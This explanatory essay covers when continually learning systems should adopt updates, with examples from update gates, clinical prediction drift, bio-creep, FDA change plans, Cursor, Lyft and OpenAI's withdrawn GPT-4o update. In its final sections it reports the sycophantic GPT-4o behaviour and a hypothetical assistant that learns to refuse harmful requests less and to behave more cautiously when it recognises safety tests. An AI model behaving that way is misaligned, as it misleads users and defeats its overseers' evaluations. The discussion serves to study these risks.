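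Branching also requires cases that both copies can attempt. Two forecasters can predict the same week's sales, but only one agent can answer a given customer's email. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, study agents that meet each case once and have no validation set, so they cannot go back and try the alternative. Their agent instead revises its stored notes after seeing how they worked in a later case, without changing the model's parameters. An operator who cannot repeat cases could randomly assign new ones to the two branches, but the comparison would be less precise than if both branches attempted the same cases.

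### Why the number of updates is not enough

Researchers often compare update policies that make the same number of updates. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, argue that this comparison can hide what a system had learned by the time it gave each answer. Their evaluation method, the Control Map, records the ordered list of updates that a system completed before each scored answer. For example, if two systems each make two updates, but one answers a question after its first update and the other after its second, only the other system can use what it learned from the second update when answering.

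The order of updates also affects the final model. Suppose the sales forecaster starts with a multiplier of 2 and a step size of 0.5, and sees one promotion that multiplies sales by 3 and another that multiplies them by 1. Its multiplier ends at 1.75 if the 3 comes first and at 2.25 if the 1 comes first. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of updates of each kind determines the final state from any starting point only if every pair of updates gives the same result in either order.

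Zhao and colleagues tested update schedules on a language model with 760 million parameters and a memory that it updates as it reads. They divided its layers into four groups. One group updated at every opportunity, one at every second, one at every fourth and one at every eighth. There are 24 ways to assign these intervals to the groups, all with the same number of updates. On 6,000 questions about a fact hidden in a long text, accuracy ranged from 19.7 to 34.2 percent depending on the assignment. They don't present the best schedule as a general rule, since they found it at one checkpoint on one task.

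Schedules that look different can also be practically identical. On a set of short questions, swapping the intervals of four and eight changed the history before only one of 1,954 answers. Under the method's assumptions, average scores can differ by at most the share of answers with different histories, multiplied by the range of the score. That limit was 0.05 percentage points here, and none of the six comparisons showed any difference. Someone who ran only this test might have concluded that scheduling doesn't matter.

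Zhao and colleagues also used the recorded histories to rule out a false finding. In one analysis, models that had made more updates before a question seemed to differ in how well they preserved unrelated answers. But when they matched pairs of runs on factors including the full order of events, all 1,600 pairs ended in identical states with identical scores on unrelated answers, so the number of earlier updates could not explain the pattern.

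### One update and a whole policy

The value of an update depends on what the system does afterwards. In the earlier calculation, a forecaster with a step size of 0.095 missed by 3, and learning from the miss had an expected gain of 0.489 per case. If the forecaster makes no further updates over 100 cases and the penalty is 10, the counterfactual utility is 38.9.

Now let both branches keep learning from every later observation. Each step shrinks the difference between their estimates by a factor of 1 − *a*, so the expected gain shrinks by (1 − *a*)². The total is

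$$\frac{0.489}{1-(1-a)^2} = \frac{0.489}{a(2-a)} \approx 2.7$$

After the penalty, the counterfactual utility of the same update is −7.3. The branch without the update catches up within a few cases, so skipping this one update makes little difference. But catching up depends on later updates, so this result doesn't justify skipping them all. To evaluate the update policy, the operator has to run one branch that follows it throughout and another that never updates.

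*When to Ponder* (2026), a study of code generation, compares a trigger with an "oracle", whose choices are determined by whether an update would help on each chunk of text. The trigger matched the oracle's choices 58 percent of the time, and random skipping matched them 52 percent of the time. But the oracle scores each chunk separately, while in operation every update changes the model used on the next chunk. The paper therefore warns that the oracle's result is not an upper limit, because another sequence of choices might do better.

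Updates can interfere with each other even when each one helps on its own. In an extreme example, 113 updates individually passed Luo and colleagues' gate but did harm when combined.

### Estimating the gain before learning

A trigger has to decide before the system computes the update. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) proves that a model's behaviour before an update cannot by itself determine the update's value. Suppose two forecasters store the multiplier as a product of two parameters, one as 2.5 × 1 and the other as 0.5 × 5. Both forecast 2.5, so no test of their forecasts can tell them apart. The correct multiplier is 1.6. After one ordinary learning step with a step size of 0.1, the first forecasts 1.87 and the second 0.25. The update reduces the first forecaster's error from 0.9 to 0.27 but raises the second's from 0.9 to 1.35.

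A trigger can still use other information to predict the gain. No method published in 2026 appears to use counterfactual utility under that name as a trigger, but some are similar. The forecaster of Regol and colleagues predicts the costs of retraining and of waiting. For single images, the closest method is probably GAIN, designed for unlabelled image streams (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Not Every Correction Helps*). Before applying a correction, GAIN estimates how much it would improve on the frozen model's prediction. GAIN changes predictions and stored statistics, not the model's parameters.

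For each image, the frozen model gives each class *k* a probability *s*<sub>k</sub>. GAIN also keeps statistics on earlier images, such as the average features of those that probably belong to each class. From these it computes a second set of probabilities, *q*<sub>k</sub>, which is the proposed correction. A third set, *v*<sub>k</sub>, evaluates the proposal. It comes from the same statistics but allows for uncertainty about each class average, which is large when few images support it. The estimated gain is

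$$G = \sum_k v_k \log\frac{q_k}{s_k}$$

This is the expected reduction in surprise from replacing the frozen model's prediction with the correction, if the *v*<sub>k</sub> are right. GAIN then blends the two predictions into one proportional to *s*<sub>k</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>*q*<sub>k</sub><sup>λ</sup>, and picks the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest expected surprise.

For example, the frozen model might give a photograph a 70 percent probability of showing a cat and 30 percent of a dog, while the correction gives 20 and 80 percent. If the evaluator gives 40 and 60, *G* is 0.087 nats, and GAIN applies a little over half of the correction (λ = 0.56). If the evaluator gives 65 and 35, the full correction has an expected loss of 0.47 nats, and GAIN applies only a tenth of it.

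The method reached 61.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C and ran 15.9 times as fast as a method that trains the model. But the proposal and the evaluator use the same statistics, which come from the system's own predictions. If the system has been mistaking cats for dogs, the mistake will affect both. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe *G* as an expected gain under their working model, not a guaranteed minimum. *G* also covers only the current image, although the corrected prediction enters the statistics and affects later predictions.

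### How good a gate has to be

A gate can measure an update's effect instead of predicting it, but its measurements are imperfect. The condition in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* is that the gains from accepted updates must outweigh the losses. Suppose a candidate has a 0.3 chance of being good, a good candidate gains 1 and a bad one loses 1, and the gate accepts 80 percent of good candidates and 20 percent of bad ones. Accepting every candidate would lose an average of 0.40 per candidate. With the gate, average gains of 0.24 outweigh average losses of 0.14, for a net gain of 0.10 per candidate, compared with 0.30 for a perfect gate. If fewer than one in five candidates were good, this gate would do worse than never updating.

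The condition covers only the cases represented in the gate's tests. In the paper's experiments, a frozen language model repaired programs and stored short written skills, and a gate tested each new skill on the current kind of task and on earlier kinds. When the agent used an accepted skill on every kind of task, its average score over the run was 0.713, versus 0.775 for an agent that never changed its memory. The skill had passed the gate's tests but did harm on kinds of task not yet included in them. Using each skill only on the kind of task that produced it raised the score to 0.816, with the same proposals and the same gate decisions.

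The gate also had little evidence for each decision, since a test group could contain as few as four tasks. If each task counts as either harmed or not, four tasks without harm only rule out a harm rate above 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Even so, across 27 further runs, the researchers observed no harm from accepting any of the 63 accepted skills. More permissive gates sometimes achieved higher average scores but accepted some skills that caused immediate losses.

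### What the evidence costs

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes replacing a policy only when the evidence for the new one is strong enough. Chandak and colleagues (2020) extended safe policy improvement to changing environments. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) credit both papers and ask how many useful updates this kind of test rejects for lack of evidence.

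Suppose an operator wants 95 percent confidence that an update does not lower accuracy by 2 percentage points or more. For each test case, the difference between the new and old models is +1 if the update corrects an error, −1 if it causes a negative flip, and 0 otherwise. A range-based bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the fact that every difference lies between −1 and +1. Even if the average difference is zero, it requires

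$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/0.05)}{0.02^2} \approx 15{,}000 \text{ pairs}$$

An exact bound also takes into account how rarely the two models disagree. If negative flips occurred in 2 percent of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases would be 0.98<sup>n</sup>. This first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 149, so 149 cases without a negative flip are enough to rule out a rate of 2 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. If the operator ignores any cases the update corrects, the test requires 236 cases with one negative flip and 313 with two. An operator who plans to add cases after seeing a flip needs a stricter test, because these calculations assume the sample size was fixed beforehand.

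Ma and Wu's example has the same pattern. With a tolerance of 5 points, three comparisons and a first attempt at updating, the range-based gate needs 4,229 pairs per comparison and the exact one needs 117. Their gate divides the 5 percent risk among all comparisons, both ends of each interval, and all future attempts. With a tolerance of 2 points, this division would raise the range-based requirement from 15,000 pairs to about 26,400 and the exact one from 149 to 296.

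Both figures are for showing that an old skill has not deteriorated. Showing that an update helps usually takes more evidence. If an update corrects 3 percent of cases and breaks 1 percent, an operator needs about 600 pairs, by a standard approximation, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the improvement with 95 percent confidence.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how long the update will stay in use. If a good update adds 2 correct answers per 100 cases, it adds 200 over 10,000 cases, and a gate that gains 0.10 of a good update's value per candidate adds 20. If the gate needs 149 pairs, it takes 298 model runs, so the test is worthwhile only if a run costs less than about a fifteenth of the value of a correct answer.

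### A gate that ran out of evidence

Ma and Wu tested several gates on a simulated robot that pushes objects a set distance. The objects differ in how easily they move, so each is a separate task. The robot starts with two tasks and learns eight more, one at a time. At each stage it produces four candidate updates, and a gate may adopt one if it improves performance on the new task by more than a set margin and lowers success on each old task by no more than 5 percentage points.

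The researchers first gave all the gates the same 256 updates, eight from each of 32 random seeds. The exact gate accepted 81 updates with 2,000 test runs per stage and 229 with 20,000. The range-based gate accepted none in either case. A third gate, which uses the observed variance of the differences, accepted none with 2,000 runs and 195 with 20,000. No accepted update violated the requirements.

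In a second experiment, each gate's decisions affected later candidates. The table shows the results with 2,000 test runs per stage. A missed opportunity is a stage where at least one candidate met the requirements but the system adopted none that did.

| Policy | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never updating | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
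| Training on the new task only | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Replay without a gate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Exact paired gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

Unconditional replay, which trains on stored examples of old tasks along with new ones and adopts every update, learned much better than the exact gate. Only 5.9 percent of its updates broke a requirement, always because the new task improved too little. With so few bad updates and no harm to old tasks, a gate could hardly improve on accepting everything. By contrast, when the model trained on the new task alone, accepting every update destroyed most of the old skills.

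The exact gate stopped accepting updates mainly because it had too few test runs. Every accepted task adds another comparison, and every attempted update leaves a smaller allowance for error. Under Ma and Wu's formulas, accepting a fourth update requires at least 185 pairs for each of six comparisons, even if no old behaviour changes, but 2,000 runs provide only 166 pairs per comparison. The gate could therefore accept at most three updates in each series of eight, or 37.5 percent, and it accepted 37.1 percent.

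Ma and Wu do not claim that their gate is a better way to learn. They built the simulator so that some updates leave old skills untouched, which suits the exact test. They did not test a physical robot. But the experiment shows that an operator should count missed opportunities as well as harmful updates, because the range-based gate had a perfect safety record but learned nothing.

### Side effects in driving models

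Updates to larger models can have much less predictable side effects. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects in two models that plan a car's path, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, updates a deployed planner on seven groups of recorded driving scenes in sequence, then compares the result with the original planner. The benchmark simulates this sequence from an existing dataset, not from a fleet on the road.

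The table shows four of the main runs. The driving score comes from a simulator in which the planner controls the car for 20 seconds. The last two columns count how many of the 56 scenarios changed between pass and fail. PlanTF originally passed 32 and Diffusion Planner passed 48. All four runs trained only small added components called adapters, and two also replayed stored scenes.

| Planner and method | Deployed score | Lowest score | Final score | Newly failed | Newly passed |
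| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanTF | 0.528 | 0.198 (update 6) | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF with replay | 0.528 | 0.362 (update 4) | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.823 | 0.318 (update 7) | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner with replay | 0.823 | 0.764 (update 4) | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |

A single update could cause most of the drop in a model's score. Without replay, Diffusion Planner averaged 0.79 over its first six updates and fell to 0.318 after the seventh. Updating PlanTF on the same seventh group of scenes raised its score from 0.198 to 0.378, partly reversing an earlier decline. Updating Diffusion Planner on the groups in reverse order, with this one first, gave a final score of 0.776.

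A gate that compared PlanTF's seventh update only with its predecessor would accept it, even though it was still far worse than the planner originally deployed. An operator who had saved the original could have done better by restoring it. A common measure of forgetting also misses this loss, because it compares the final score for each group of scenes with the score just after the planner learned that group, when most of the loss in PlanTF's runs was already present.

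Whether an update looked better than the deployed model also depended on the test. One test that needs less computation measures the distance between the planned path and the recorded human one, without having the planner drive in simulation. By that measure, the updated PlanTF was better than the deployed model in 6 of 12 runs, but its simulated driving was worse in all 12. After one run that retrained all its parameters, for instance, the average distance fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres, so a gate using this test would have approved the update, even though the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.364.

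None of the update methods measurably improved on the deployed planners in simulated driving. The main tests were small, so the gain of 0.005 for Diffusion Planner with replay has a 95 percent interval from −0.042 to +0.062. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, every final planner that Li and colleagues tested scored below the deployed one. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss but still did not beat the deployed planner's driving score. On this evidence, a gate could have done no better than reject nearly every update, but that policy would have been wrong for the simulated robot with replay.

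### Reusing the test cases

A gate becomes less reliable if it tests many candidates on the same cases and reports the winner's score. If 20 candidates are all harmful and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The operator could limit each candidate's chance of passing by luck to 0.25 percent, but this would raise the minimum number of pairs in the 2-point example from 149 to 297 for every candidate.

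Picking the winner on reused cases and then testing only the winner on fresh ones takes fewer runs. *Selection Is Not Learning* uses this approach in a gate called HeirCommit, which replaces the current model only if the chosen successor beats it on fresh cases. In two of three self-training systems, the gate turned a loss across the pool of updates into a gain. Rejecting an updated model need not waste its data, since in the same paper, training a later model on records from rounds whose model the gate rejected added 0.66 percentage points.

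Each successive update also needs fresh cases, because the system may otherwise adapt to the test. Ma and Wu use each set of test results for only one decision and give attempt *t* an error allowance of 6δ/(π²*t*²), where π is the usual constant and δ is the total risk. For δ = 5 percent, the allowance is about 3 percent for the first attempt and 0.03 percent for the tenth, and the allowances never total more than 5 percent. For a single one-sided test in the 2-point example, the minimum number of pairs rises from 173 at the first attempt to 401 at the tenth and 629 at the hundredth.

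Generating test cases with a simulator takes fewer resources, but fresh simulated cases don't correct a wrong simulator. Ma and Wu fitted a straight-line model to a curved process and searched for the action that worked best in the model. After 256 queries, the model's estimate of that action's success rate was 40.8 points too high when the search reused its simulated cases and 41.9 points too high when every query got fresh ones. When the real process was a straight line, the gaps were 0.15 and 0.32 points.

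### Effects beyond the test

A short test can reject an update whose benefits would have appeared later. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, models trained with one version of the constraint retained, on average over eight runs, 30 percent of their old answers after 16 updates but 98 percent at the end of training. A gate that tested a model with such a loss after the sixteenth update would probably have stopped its training. But deploying every intermediate model would have exposed users to the temporary loss. Training a separate copy and testing its updates as a block, as the checked agents in ALFWorld did, avoids both problems but delays improvements for users.

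A longer test cannot cover every later effect, because the operator doesn't know which cases will arrive or what the next updates will be. Ma and Wu's guarantee assumes the cases come from a fixed distribution, and it doesn't cover future drift or any task the gate doesn't test. Small losses can also add up over many updates, even if each loss stays within the tolerance.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when validated gains do add up. They study agents that change their prompts, code and tools while their model stays frozen. For each candidate, their gate estimates the gain from tasks that the current agent fails, and how much the results change on tasks that it handles well. If *L* is the contribution from failed tasks, *Z* the current failure rate and δ the average size of the change on the others, the overall gain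 is at least

$$L-(1-Z)\delta$$

For instance, if an agent fails 20 percent of its tasks and an edit corrects a quarter of these, *L* is 0.05. If results on the other tasks change by an average of 4 points, in either direction, the edit gains at least 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.018. When these values are estimates, the gate subtracts margins for error from this minimum and accepts the edit only if the result is positive. Over many updates, the total gain is, with high probability, at least the sum of the minimum gains, provided the reward and the task distribution stay fixed and the total risk of error stays small. If the distribution changes, the guaranteed total falls by the accumulated drift.

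The gate eventually stops accepting edits because, once the model is close to perfect, even a harmless edit can gain too little to cover the margins for error and the allowance for lost successes. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's losses on previously successful tasks can accept edits beyond this point, but confirming smaller and smaller gains can take more and more evaluation.

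They also construct a case in which the first update succeeds but leaves the agent unable to produce another acceptable one. For example, an agent might improve its results by deleting slow code that it needs to find further improvements. A model whose parameters lose plasticity has a similar problem. In both cases, the first update was validated correctly, but the validation gave no information about later updates.

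One way to check for this problem is to let each candidate learn again before judging it. *Third Eye* (2026) describes such a test for language models that learn from corrections of their own failed attempts. Three candidates start from the same parent model and train on different batches of verified corrections. Each candidate then generates new corrections and trains on them in three separate branches. A branch that does not produce enough verified corrections for a full batch ends with its parameters unchanged. The design takes up to 12 training runs to compare three candidates and covers only one update beyond the first.

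## What systems in operation show

A system in operation is exposed to drift that no experimenter designed, and its users react to its output. Simulations and replays usually leave out those reactions. But operators often learn the correct answers late, and once they have installed an update everywhere, they can no longer observe how the old version would have performed. Hospitals have some of the best records of these problems.

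### Drift in clinical risk models

EuroSCORE is a clinical risk model that estimates a patient's probability of dying after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarizes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, at the start of that record, the average predicted risk was 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6 percent, while deaths had fallen to 2.8 percent. The model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk, was about as good as before, but its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, had become much worse.

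An operator can repair calibration without retraining the whole model. If *z* is the log odds that the model gives a patient, recalibration replaces it with

$$z_{\text{new}} = a + b\,z$$

Intercept correction changes only *a*, linear recalibration changes both numbers, and flexible recalibration uses a curve instead of a line. Refitting re-estimates every predictor's weight. For EuroSCORE in 2011, an intercept correction would have cut every patient's predicted odds of death to roughly a third without changing the ranking of patients. A predicted risk of 20 percent would have become about 8 percent.

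Other drift is sudden. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one hospital model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, began issuing 43 percent more alerts, and its operators temporarily switched it off. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Emerging algorithmic bias* as a reason for continuous monitoring.

Monitoring needs outcomes, which can be rare as well as late. As a rule of thumb, Van Calster and colleagues suggest testing a model on at least 100 to 200 patients who had the outcome. If 1 percent of surgical patients die within 30 days, a hospital with 2,000 operations a year needs five years to record 100 deaths. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pools data from hospitals across the country, records that many in less than a month. A single hospital may therefore be unable to tell whether its model needs an update or whether the last update worked.

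### Choosing the simplest adequate repair

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that chooses whether to leave a model unchanged, recalibrate it or refit it. The test fits each option to random resamples of recent patients and scores the resulting predictions by the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. A second round of resampling estimates how much these scores vary by chance. The test then picks the simplest option that is not significantly worse than the best.

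In simulations, the test generally selected no change when nothing had shifted, and no change or a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients had. It selected intercept correction when the outcome became more or less common, and refitting when the relation between predictors and outcome changed. On real VA admissions, however, small samples led it to select simpler repairs than later performance would have justified, because even a large improvement may not be statistically significant when there is little data.

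Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* combines this test with a trigger. The system keeps a running estimate of calibration, and a drift detector raises an alarm when calibration gets worse. The detector also selects which recent patients' data the system uses to repair the model.

Fixed schedules have performed worse than this kind of data-driven updating. *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) found that the test mostly recommended occasional recalibration, and that models updated this way were better calibrated than models that were never updated or were refitted every year. Another replay used 90,295 VA heart catheterizations to test a model that predicts kidney injury. With the original model, 75 injuries occurred for every 100 predicted. Five annual retrainings brought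 this to 94, while the monitored model reached 101 after one retraining and two recalibrations.

These comparisons changed both the timing and the method of updating, so they do not show which produced the gain. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* suggests, using data from lung-transplant patients, that the method matters a great deal. Recalibration worked about equally well at different update intervals, while refitting never beat it and often needed much more data to match it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that updated whenever their average calibration error exceeded 3 percentage points. Every method cut the error by about 10 percentage points from the original model's, and correcting only the intercept worked almost as well as full recalibration.

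Updating can also make calibration worse. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the models that updated were further from ideal calibration than the unchanged model when the event rate was constant, but the unchanged model got steadily worse when the rate drifted. The single-parameter forecaster behaves the same way, because updating towards a target that hasn't moved only adds noise.

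An update that makes a model more accurate on average can make it less accurate for a smaller group. Suppose a model overestimates risk by 2 points for men and is exactly right for women, and 91 percent of patients are men, as in the VA's surgical records. Lowering every prediction by the average error of 1.8 points almost corrects the predictions for men but leaves those for women 1.8 points too low. Davis and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.74 million VA operations. Over ten years, their system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. When gaps in performance between Black and White patients or between women and men had changed, updating sometimes closed them and sometimes widened them, and a gate that checks only overall calibration cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

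Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that Davis's algorithms also maintained the models in a live trial at several centres. The trial also gave clinicians a dashboard of their patients' outcomes, so we cannot tell from its results how much of any improvement came from updating the models.

### When a model changes its own record

In the replays, researchers could run several models on the same patients, but this comparison is much harder when a model already guides care. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would die without extra treatment. The model raises an alert for all 100, and treatment saves half of the 20, so the records show 10 deaths. The model now seems to overestimate the risk, and a calibration alarm may go off because the alerts worked. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model may predict a risk of 10 percent and stop raising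 alerts, and without the treatment, deaths will return to 20 in every 100.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, HealthDay reported. They set a mortality model to identify 90 percent of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. Retraining the model once lowered its specificity by 9 to 39 percent. Another model in the same hospital can also distort the records. The mortality model's specificity was 8 to 15 percent lower when it was built after a kidney-injury model was already in use.

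*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, proposes keeping a group of patients whose care the score does not guide. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence, so the hospital can train a new model on some of them and compare it with the old one on the rest. But these patients also miss the benefits of the score. If score-guided care saves one life per 1,000 patients, a holdout set of 5,000 leads to about five additional deaths. A smaller set leads to fewer, but gives everyone else a less accurate model.

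### Bio-creep

Updates can each pass an accurate test and still add up to a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a gate accepts any new model that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the current one. The first model is right 90 percent of the time, and each of ten updates loses 0.9 points. The gate correctly approves all ten, and accuracy falls to 81 percent. A gate that applied the same limit but compared each candidate with the original model would have rejected the second update, which was 1.8 points less accurate than the original.

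A series of drugs, each tested as not much worse than the last, can decline in the same way, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it for diagnostic software. A developer might unintentionally propose worse models, for example by using fewer measurements to save money or by overfitting.

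In the simulations, a candidate had to be better than its reference model on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or specificity, and at most 5 points worse on the other. Requiring improvement on one measure does not prevent bio-creep. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Both can pass, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

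Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies in 50 runs of each simulation. The table shows sensitivity in percent, averaged over time and runs.

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals rise and fall | Retraining on growing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Accept every proposal | – | 76.2 | 92.2 |
| Compare with the first model | 78.1 | 76.6 | 84.5 |
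| Compare with the latest model | 76.1 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| Compare with all approved models | 78.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 |

When proposals got steadily worse, comparing each one only with the latest approved model led to bio-creep, and sensitivity fell from 78.8 percent for the original model to 71.5 percent by the end. Accepting every proposal ended in a useless model, so the table leaves out that policy's average. Comparing each proposal with the original model prevented most of the decline, but it worked badly when the quality of proposals rose and fell, because once the system had improved, a much worse update could still pass if it was acceptable next to the weak original.

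The last policy in the table avoided both problems. It requires a new model to be acceptable compared with every previously approved model, and it limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. A variant that relaxes this limit after proven improvements did about equally well. Both policies were slower to approve good updates. When the developer retrained on more and more data, accepting every update was best by a wide margin, as it was for the simulated robot that replayed old tasks.

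These safeguards depend on the ranking of models staying stable. In another simulation, the better of two models changed over time, and updates that were worse on average looked better at certain moments. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the error limits of such methods hold only if all the data come from the same distribution.

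### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only medical algorithms that stayed fixed. US law now lets it authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission for each one. Nonbinding FDA guidance, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, sets out what the agency expects in a plan.

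A plan has three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against preset acceptance criteria and release the update. The third, the impact assessment, compares each modified version of the device with the unmodified version, weighs benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

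Assessing the combined effect addresses the main cause of bio-creep. But under the guidance, the manufacturer chooses the statistical test, subject to the FDA's review. A protocol that compares every version only with the original device could allow the later declines that Feng and colleagues found with that policy.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI trained the new version, so the model did not update itself, but the case shows how a test of an update's effects can miss the harm. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had become too eager to please, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

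Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small share of users while others kept the old one, which allowed a direct comparison with and without the update. The results suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. It later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

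According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI tested the combined version, but the tests did not reveal the harm.

The problem was the measure of performance. Suppose that 100 users describe a reckless plan, and the old model talks most of them out of it while the new one praises it. If users prefer praise, a comparison of their ratings will favour the new model, and adding more users will make that result more certain. Counterfactual utility depends on how well performance is measured, and users' immediate reactions may not reflect later effects on their lives. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block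 a release even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day because it still had a copy.

### Systems that learn from their users

Some commercial systems learn continually from what their users do. Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed agents should never stop learning, give two main examples. The first is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

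In the company's own report, *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Training needs data from the current version, because reactions to an older version's suggestions no longer accurately indicate how to adjust the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to collect the data for the next one, and a full cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

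Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, but programmers had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79.

Behdin and colleagues treat this as evidence for agents that never stop learning, but the gain might have come from a single round of training on good feedback. The new model was compared with an earlier model, not with a copy of itself that stopped learning after its first week. Acceptance also measures only a programmer's immediate reaction, so an accepted suggestion counts as a success even if it has a hidden bug.

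The second example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. It learns to estimate a driver's likely future earnings from a given position and keeps revising these estimates as trips take place. Every match also moves a driver, which changes the choices available for the next rider.

An ordinary split test would give misleading results here. If half the riders used the new system, it might give them the nearest drivers and leave the other half with more distant ones, and so look better than it would if everyone used it. Lyft therefore ran switchback experiments, which alternate whole areas between the old and new systems from one period to the next. A weakness of this design is that each period starts with the drivers wherever the previous system left them.

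*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre et al., 2024) describes weeks of such tests in most of Lyft's markets before the full release in 2021, and estimates that the new system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. These tests give stronger evidence than a comparison of revenue before and after the release. But they compared a new matching method with the old one, so the estimated gain combines any benefit from continual learning with the benefit of considering drivers' future earnings. To measure the value of continual learning, Lyft would need to test a third version that used the new method with estimates frozen at the start.

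### Language models and the expiry of safety tests

Unlike Cursor Tab, the leading general-purpose language models keep their parameters fixed while people use them, though developers may collect conversations to train a later release. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is retrieving stored text. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reported that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model that updates its parameters from live conversations. Developers often cannot tell which conversations a model should learn from, and training on all of them can damage its existing abilities.

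Specialized products have moved closer to continuous updating. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on data from its users and releases new versions as often as every five hours. Each update is still a separate release, not a change in the middle of a conversation, but this schedule leaves little time to test each version.

Safety tests cover the parameters that the testers examined, so later learning could make the results out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant. The assistant might learn about software attacks from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to refuse less often, because most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. It could even learn to recognize safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them.

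The second of these could happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal are honest programmers and five are criminals. If the assistant gives in, all 100 may be satisfied. A reward based on satisfaction would therefore not reveal the five harmful cases, just as user ratings did not reveal sycophancy to OpenAI.

Retesting every version would take many test cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, testers need about 3,000 representative requests with no failures. A system that releases a version every two hours would need 36,000 a day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that a model might learn from the tests. Testers can avoid this by running them on a separate copy with updating switched off, as Luo and colleagues did when they restored the model's state after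 each test.

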